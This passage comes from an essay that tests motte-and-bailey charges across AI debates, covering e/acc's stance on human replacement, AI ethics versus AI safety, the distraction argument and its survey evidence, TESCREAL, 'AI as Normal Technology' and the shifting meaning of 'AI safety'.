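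Readers of the post disputed that account. One relayed a friend's view that it was a smear to say Jezos would accept a murderous AI. According to the friend, Jezos had said he did not expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. The friend described e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default", in which markets will make AI behave well because exterminating humanity would be an enormous economic loss. Another reader quoted the manifesto's claim that there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligence (clever AI with no inner experience), because conscious minds will outcompete it.

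The quotation about zombies shows that Jezos cares about consciousness, which some of his critics had denied. But conscious machines could exist without humans, so the quotation doesn't show that he cares whether humans survive. The friend's point about markets is a stronger defence. If Jezos expects markets to protect people, he does not favour building AI "even if" it replaces them. Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky would then have mistaken a disagreement about facts for one about values.

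The forecast has weak support. A third reader asked for evidence that conscious minds have a competitive advantage, and for evidence that zombies do. A fourth pointed out that the first artificial general intelligence will probably not be conscious, which would be a reason for e/acc to slow down. Land looked at the same markets and concluded that they treat people as "human capital", which companies replace when they find something cheaper.

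The manifesto's claim that consciousness must move to "non-biological substrates" could mean either that people will copy their minds into computers or that machines will succeed them. A reader who would be happy to live as an upload suggested that some of the hatred of Jezos came from this confusion, and another accused Jezos of deliberately hiding his meaning behind irony and jargon. The phrase could serve as a Troll's truism, with uploading as the milder reading, although even uploading is much more exotic than the claim that technology has been good for people.

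### The fifteen per cent

Mowshowitz does not think most of the movement agrees with its founder, Jezos. He cites surveys in which "perhaps roughly 15%" of people willing to put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the position he attributes to Jezos. He says the majority want people to survive, and suspects they have not thought the matter through.

This rough figure can be used to test Shackel's view that critics can charge a movement collectively. If about 150 of every 1,000 people with the label would accept human extinction, a critic who accused one at random of accepting it would be wrong about 85% of the time. By that count the extinctionists look like a weak man, much like the few violent believers whom critics use to discredit religion in general, an example from *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*.

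The comparison fails in one respect, because those violent believers did not found the religion. If Mowshowitz reads Jezos correctly, the 150 include the man who started e/acc and co-wrote its principles. Someone who criticizes the manifesto is therefore criticizing e/acc's own account of itself. The other 850 can fairly object if the critic says they all believe it, but not merely because they outnumber its author.

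Shackel's charge would apply to the whole group only if the 850 also professed the same doctrine and provided cover for the 150. A word in a profile is weak evidence of a shared doctrine. *What is up with e/acc*, a discussion on LessWrong, says that most of e/acc is "entirely apolitical" and just likes new technology. It also describes a faction that considers the AI that turns everything into paperclips fanciful but seriously fears that officials will use AI to stay in power forever. People who disagree on doctrine can still oppose the same things, and The New Atlantis observes that e/acc is surer of what it is against, mainly AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time.

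Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) offers somewhat better evidence that a modest claim is used as cover for a bold one. Written by an admirer of an older and more revolutionary accelerationism, it complains of the "disgruntled responses" from leading e/acc figures when people lump them in with their predecessors. It quotes Garry Tan, the president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who put technological optimism and human abundance "at the core of e/acc". This is a wrong summary of the 2022 manifesto, which hardly mentions human abundance, but it may well describe what Tan and most other members believe. Tan, a prominent supporter, makes the modest claim in this quotation but not the bold one, and the quotation does not show anyone returning to the bold claim afterwards.

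Mike Solana, a technology writer who was furious with Forbes, offered a different defence, saying that e/acc was not a cult or even a movement, only "a funny, technologically progressive meme". Mowshowitz called this gaslighting. He replied that memes do not write several manifestos, put loyalty badges in people's profiles or demand that everyone choose a side. One of his readers objected that groups of people who share a meme do all of these things.

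If Solana's defence were true, it would work against Shackel's collective charge, since a joke has no adherents. But it would also mean that e/acc has no position on AI to defend, and Jezos and bayeslord plainly thought that they had one. Irony is a convenient retreat because people who claim it concede nothing. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says, "Wait, I thought e/acc was ironic", and another explains that it isn't.

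Mowshowitz advised the reasonable majority to drop the label and state their own positions and reasons. The 850 could easily clear themselves by doing so, and the advice is close to Alexander's, which was to argue about specific propositions. But keeping the label does not prove them guilty, since people also use labels to find friends, investors and an audience.

### From "should" to "must"

*What are some good critiques of e/acc* also contains the most direct description of accelerationists changing position under pressure. It says they argue that people should serve entropy but, when challenged, say instead that resistance is pointless. Palladium warns of the same "tricky double game", in which accelerationists call the outcome inevitable to demoralize their opponents and persuade them to embrace it.

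The claim that resisting AI progress is pointless differs from the claim that we should accelerate it, just as the inevitability of death doesn't mean we should hasten it. Retreating from the second claim to the first is evasive, but "resistance is pointless" makes a poor motte because it is also a bold claim that many people would dispute. Governments have slowed other technologies, and Andreessen himself complains that they "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission. The claim is also hard to reconcile with e/acc's own programme, since there would be no need for a movement to accelerate AI or fight regulators if the universe were going to produce superhuman AI on schedule whatever anyone did.

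### Charges against AI safety

Other writers on the same forums have explicitly used Shackel's term against people who worry about AI. One target is the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to test its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and to stop making them bigger if its safeguards fall behind. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* saw "a bit of a Motte-and-Bailey" in how people talked about these policies, and was especially suspicious of the name after seeing others redefine terms such as "AI alignment".

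Another critic of the policies argued that a good one would name the tests, the abilities they look for and the scores at which the company will stop, and that few people worried about AI would object to that. The critic feared that policymakers would think too highly of policies that lacked such commitments. On this reading, the motte is that a strict policy would be useful, and the bailey is that the existing policies make scaling responsible. The charge is plausible because strict policies and the existing ones share a name. It would be stronger with an example of someone who retreated to the motte and later returned to the bailey.

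*Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, a LessWrong discussion, is more unusual because participants consider using the technique themselves. One argues that humanity will need to do "some pretty nuanced things" about AI. Pushing through a single measure by damaging everyone's ability to think clearly would not be enough, in this participant's view, because a few dozen world leaders and company heads will need a lasting understanding of the problem. Another mostly agrees but thinks some things are worth sacrificing, and weighs "some mild motte-and-bailey" as a way to use a broad coalition of people worried about AI "as a battering ram".

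Such a coalition would resemble the one that Mowshowitz criticized. It would unite people worried about job losses, deepfakes or extinction, and the narrow worry would benefit from the popularity of the broad one. The discussion shows that at least one person recognized the tactic and considered its drawbacks. It is not evidence that AI safety groups have adopted it.

### Speed and steering

Later critics of e/acc also describe a respectable surface over something worse, usually without using Shackel's term. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, from May 2025, argues that a "techno-optimist smile" covers an impulse to subordinate human dignity to technology. It objects to e/acc's choice of "accelerate or die" and to the habit of dismissing doubters as "decels" and "doomers". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that both e/acc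 and effective altruism "sound reasonable" at first but put a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses. These are accusations of hypocrisy, which could be true even of people who have never changed their stated position.

In a 2023 post, Mowshowitz passed on a prediction that e/acc would be gone by the end of 2024. It was still around in April 2026, when a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* presented a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The programme notes for a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* define e/acc as "pushing progress forward as quickly as possible" and do not mention replacing humanity. Buterin's alternative, "d/acc", is to accelerate more carefully to avoid concentrating power or losing control of AI. The general benefits of technology are little use to Verdon as a motte here, because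 Buterin also wants acceleration and disputes only whether anyone should steer it.

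## Charges between AI ethics and AI safety

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's work on AI safety at OpenAI, told an audience that he had until recently thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same thing. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other", like the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python. Häggström (2024) repeats the joke in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks it exaggerates, though less than he would like.

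Häggström traces the quarrel mainly to competition for attention and money. He found that nearly all the calls for the other side to step back came from AI ethics, although he had expected each side to accuse the other of taking too much. People in AI safety rarely objected to work on bias or privacy, and mostly resented the demand that they stop talking about extinction. Häggström admits that he sympathizes more with the safety side, and he bases his finding on reading and conversation rather than a count.

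### Existential risk as a distraction

The modest claim in this dispute, which nobody would deny, is that attention is limited. A minister who spends an hour on rogue superintelligence cannot spend the same hour on biased hiring software. Critics of AI safety make the bolder claims that talk of existential risk draws concern away from present harms and that the people who promote it intend this effect.

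A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the first of these charges, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). A committee of the UK House of Lords was milder. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated but did not rule out a catastrophe. It said these fears must not distract policymakers, but did not claim that they already had.

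The modest claim does not imply the bold ones, as Häggström shows with a simple model. Suppose AI ethics gets 60 units of attention and AI safety gets 40, and safety then gains 20. If the total stays at 100, ethics falls to 40. But if the publicity makes people more interested in the effects of AI generally, and the total rises to 130, ethics rises to 70. Evidence is needed to tell which of these happens.

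In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested for this distraction in ordinary readers. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

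The headlines about existential risk did make people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The headlines' effects on ratings of present harms were as follows:

| Study | Participants | Capability (1 to 5) | Likelihood (1 to 10) | Impact (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
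| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | +0.18 | not asked | not asked |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | not asked | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

If existential risk had distracted these readers from present harms, the changes in the table would be negative. The only negative change is the fall in rated impact in May. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Only the rise in February is clearly significant after the correction. Even after reading about existential risks, participants still rated present harms as more likely.

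This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but it has no bearing on anyone's motives and little on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention among the open questions. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm as serious without having to choose between them, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose which harms they investigate.

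Some people on the safety side have claimed more than the experiments support. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, reports that Hoes checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Treating a result about survey participants as if it also covered legislatures and funders is arguing from a motte to a bailey, although the paper's flatly worded title makes the mistake easy.

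There is less evidence about institutions. Häggström cites signs that AI ethics gained attention and resources during the rest of 2023, after two open letters had brought existential risk to wide public attention, but too much else changed that year to be sure of the cause. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the distraction argument into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: hype and investment increase, technology executives gain influence, companies steer debate towards the future, and politicians legislate for the future. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms.

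Their best example of a politician is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They find the argument "largely unsupported", but accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the first of the two open letters, and one governor's decisions are a small sample. Still, the burden of proof is on the critics who say that existential risk has captured policy, and they have mostly relied on anecdotes too.

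Kayser-Bril (2026) makes the claim about motives forcefully in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, which contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives point to a much larger harm in the future. In March 2023 some of these executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language of existential risk and praised the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

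This order of events fits a deliberate diversion, but it also fits real alarm among executives and officials after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The broken moratorium is better evidence of insincerity, though an executive could reply that pausing alone would only have let a rival take the lead. Kayser-Bril doubts that there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked. Executives who exploited the story in this way may also have believed it.

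None of this amounts to a motte-and-bailey. The modest and bold claims differ, and critics do assert the bold ones, but they do not retreat to the modest ones when challenged. A critic using the tactic would have answered Hoes and Gilardi by saying that the claim was only ever that attention is limited, and would later have gone back to calling existential risk a distraction. Pointing to institutions instead is not such a retreat, because a claim about institutions is no easier to defend than one about readers, and the *Nature* editors were concerned with regulation from the start. Kayser-Bril can be faulted for repeating the boldest version a year after Hoes and Gilardi published their results, without mentioning those results, but not for retreating to the modest claim.

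Calling something a distraction also assumes that it deserves less attention than it gets. Häggström quotes Meredith Whittaker, whom he counts as an AI ethicist, dismissing existential risk as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". If she is right, any attention existential risk takes from present harms is wasted, but taking some could be justified if the risk is real. Häggström complains that his opponents rarely give arguments about whether it is real, and experiments with headlines cannot settle that question.

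### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, published "The TESCREAL Bundle" in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. The acronym covers seven movements:

- transhumanism, which wants to enhance human beings with technology
- extropianism and cosmism, which look forward to settling space and creating new kinds of mind
- singularitarianism, which expects superhuman AI fairly soon
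- rationalism, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future

The modest claim is that the TESCREAL movements share members, history and assumptions, and the bold claim is that they form a single dangerous ideology. Gebru and Torres put eugenics in their paper's subtitle, and Häggström says they spend page after page connecting the bundle with eugenics, racism and Christian ideas about the end of the world. Torres has elsewhere called TESCREALism "profoundly dangerous" and a new secular religion, in passages that Brennan quotes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

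Brennan accepts the modest claim and defends it well. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing until one explains American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would notice that both parties believe in elections and in the right to criticize rulers.

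The same comparison shows what is wrong with the bold claim, since nobody would hold Democrats responsible for the Republican platform. Brennan complains that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted the rest, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists or extropians. Brennan also argues that the philosophy makes less difference than Torres thinks. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought that was the largest risk would have to consider banning airplanes. The disagreement is about facts, since longtermists work on AI instead because they think it is more likely to kill everyone.

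Häggström reports that Torres replies to the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen by arguing that people who now call for slower AI development come from the same tradition as the accelerationists, and will join them in the race to superintelligence once they believe they know how to control it. This resembles a motte-and-bailey charge, except that Torres only predicts the return to the bailey. Häggström concedes that the description already fits the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, since they signed the 2023 statement on extinction while racing ahead. It fits Häggström himself less well, because he writes openly of the "enormous benefits" of getting advanced AI right and so would not be revealing a hidden aim if he later welcomed it.

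Gebru and Torres assert the bold claim, and a defender who answered Brennan by saying that the TESCREAL label only describes shared assumptions would be retreating to a motte. But neither Brennan nor Häggström quotes Gebru or Torres making that retreat, and Brennan doesn't use Shackel's term. In a February 2024 podcast, Torres repeated the bold claim without first retreating from it, saying that little was left to do except point the finger at those responsible, namely capitalism and the TESCREAL movement. Brennan does suggest a possible retreat on a related subject. Torres has called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and Brennan wonders whether this overstates a wiser view, that people should avoid inventions that pose an outsized risk. But that milder view is Brennan's suggestion, so it doesn't show that Torres retreats to it.

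Häggström makes a more damaging accusation, that Gebru and Torres quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton selectively. Hinton said that superhuman AI was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, but added that those problems are happening now and that people need to confront them urgently. According to Häggström, Gebru and Torres quoted the comparison and cut the addition. Without it, Hinton seems to dismiss present harms, when he was only ranking them below another danger.

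### "Normal" technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject predictions of both doom and utopia. The title of their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, could serve as a Troll's truism. It can be read as the reassuring claim that AI is nothing special, or as the more defensible claim that AI is a powerful technology of a kind the world has seen before.

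"AI as Normal Technology", by Narayanan and Kapoor, says in its second sentence that even electricity and the internet count as "normal", so the word does not mean that AI will have little impact. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must turn new methods into products, and people and institutions must then learn to use them. Electric generators did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

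A critic could call the comparison with electricity the motte and the claim about policy the bailey. Published complaints have been about the comparison itself. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The word "normal" also fits poorly with the authors' forecast that controlling AI will make up more and more of people's work.

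In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, which they had renamed AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that powerful technologies have always had unforeseen social effects. They said "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted to signal their opposition to people who treat AI as an exception. They called their thesis "a very weak claim" that was "almost tautological" in many readers' minds, and said that "normal" had no more specific meaning for readers to find.

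That comes close to saying they only ever meant the modest claim. It also understates the thesis. Their restatement includes the claim that self-improving AI systems would still run into limits that better design could not overcome, which Scott Alexander and others dispute. The original essay's predictions that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests, are also far from tautologies.

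Even so, the charge fails on the third test, because the authors did not limit themselves to the weak claim. In the guide, they repeat that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They had also defined "normal" before anyone challenged them. Shackel thought Foucault's special definition of "truth" gave him a way to escape objections. Foucault's claims lose their excitement once the definition replaces the word. The case against drastic policy does not depend on the everyday sense of "normal", because it rests on separate arguments about where risks arise and how people can control machines.

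The guide says that these arguments have little to do with the economic ones, and that someone can accept one set and doubt the other. The economic arguments were especially popular with readers, including people in charge of AI strategy at companies. Readers who were persuaded that AI will spread slowly through offices, and concluded that governments don't need to do anything drastic about it, moved from the motte to the bailey on their own.

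Narayanan and Kapoor also write in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which they thought was nowhere close. Fourteen months later, the head of Anthropic proposed a speed limit to prevent it. If AI does achieve recursive self-improvement, they will have to give up some of their claims or find a new defence, and critics will be able to see which they do.

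### The double meaning of "AI safety"

People in AI ethics could make the same charge against AI safety. Almost everyone wants safe products, so a group could win support for "AI safety" by talking about faulty medical software and then spend the money on preventing a takeover by superintelligence. It is hard to find a critic who makes exactly this complaint, but several come close.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the meaning of "safety" has broadened. In engineering, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, and by harm engineers have mostly meant physical harm. In discussions of AI, "safety" has come to cover existential risk, systemic injustice and damage to users' emotional wellbeing. Fearnley and Habli attribute the change mainly to developments in the technology, though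 they call the scope of the word "inherently political" because it affects who gets funding and which risks governments regulate.

The word "safety" has come to cover the concerns of AI ethics as well as extinction. After the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration had extended safety to human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". Someone who thinks AI safety borrowed its reputation from engineering would have to say the same of campaigners against biased algorithms.

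*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of exploiting an "altered and unfounded definition of safety" to get AI into defence systems under weaker standards than the military normally applies. This is almost the opposite of using the word "safety" to slow AI down.

There is a motive for the switch. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilization, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* openly recommends something similar, saying that visible short-term benefits can "legitimize and sustain" long-term investment in existential risk. A group that followed this advice honestly would deliver the short-term benefits and say what else it was doing. The group would be using a motte-and-bailey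 if it named only the short-term work when challenged, then went back to presenting the prevention of extinction as the field's real purpose.

A motte-and-bailey charge would be difficult to prove against many safety organizations, because they state the alarming meaning of "AI safety" first. The European Network for AI Safety, for example, defines its subject as safeguarding humanity from "uncontrollable AI scenarios", so a donor who reads that definition has no reason to expect a programme of product testing.

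Another reply is to accept the broad meaning and apply it consistently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They regret the tendency to define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems, and want people to judge each project on its merits. Under their definition, moving from faulty software to extinction doesn't change the meaning of "safety", since the term covers both. But a fundraiser could still use the popularity of one project to raise money for another.

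Fearnley and Habli discuss the "safety case", which would help with both. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and engineers write them in industries such as nuclear power and transport. A developer who writes one for an AI system has to specify which harms it covers and why the remaining risk is acceptable. If the developer later claims that the system is safe in a wider sense, anyone can compare the claim with the document.
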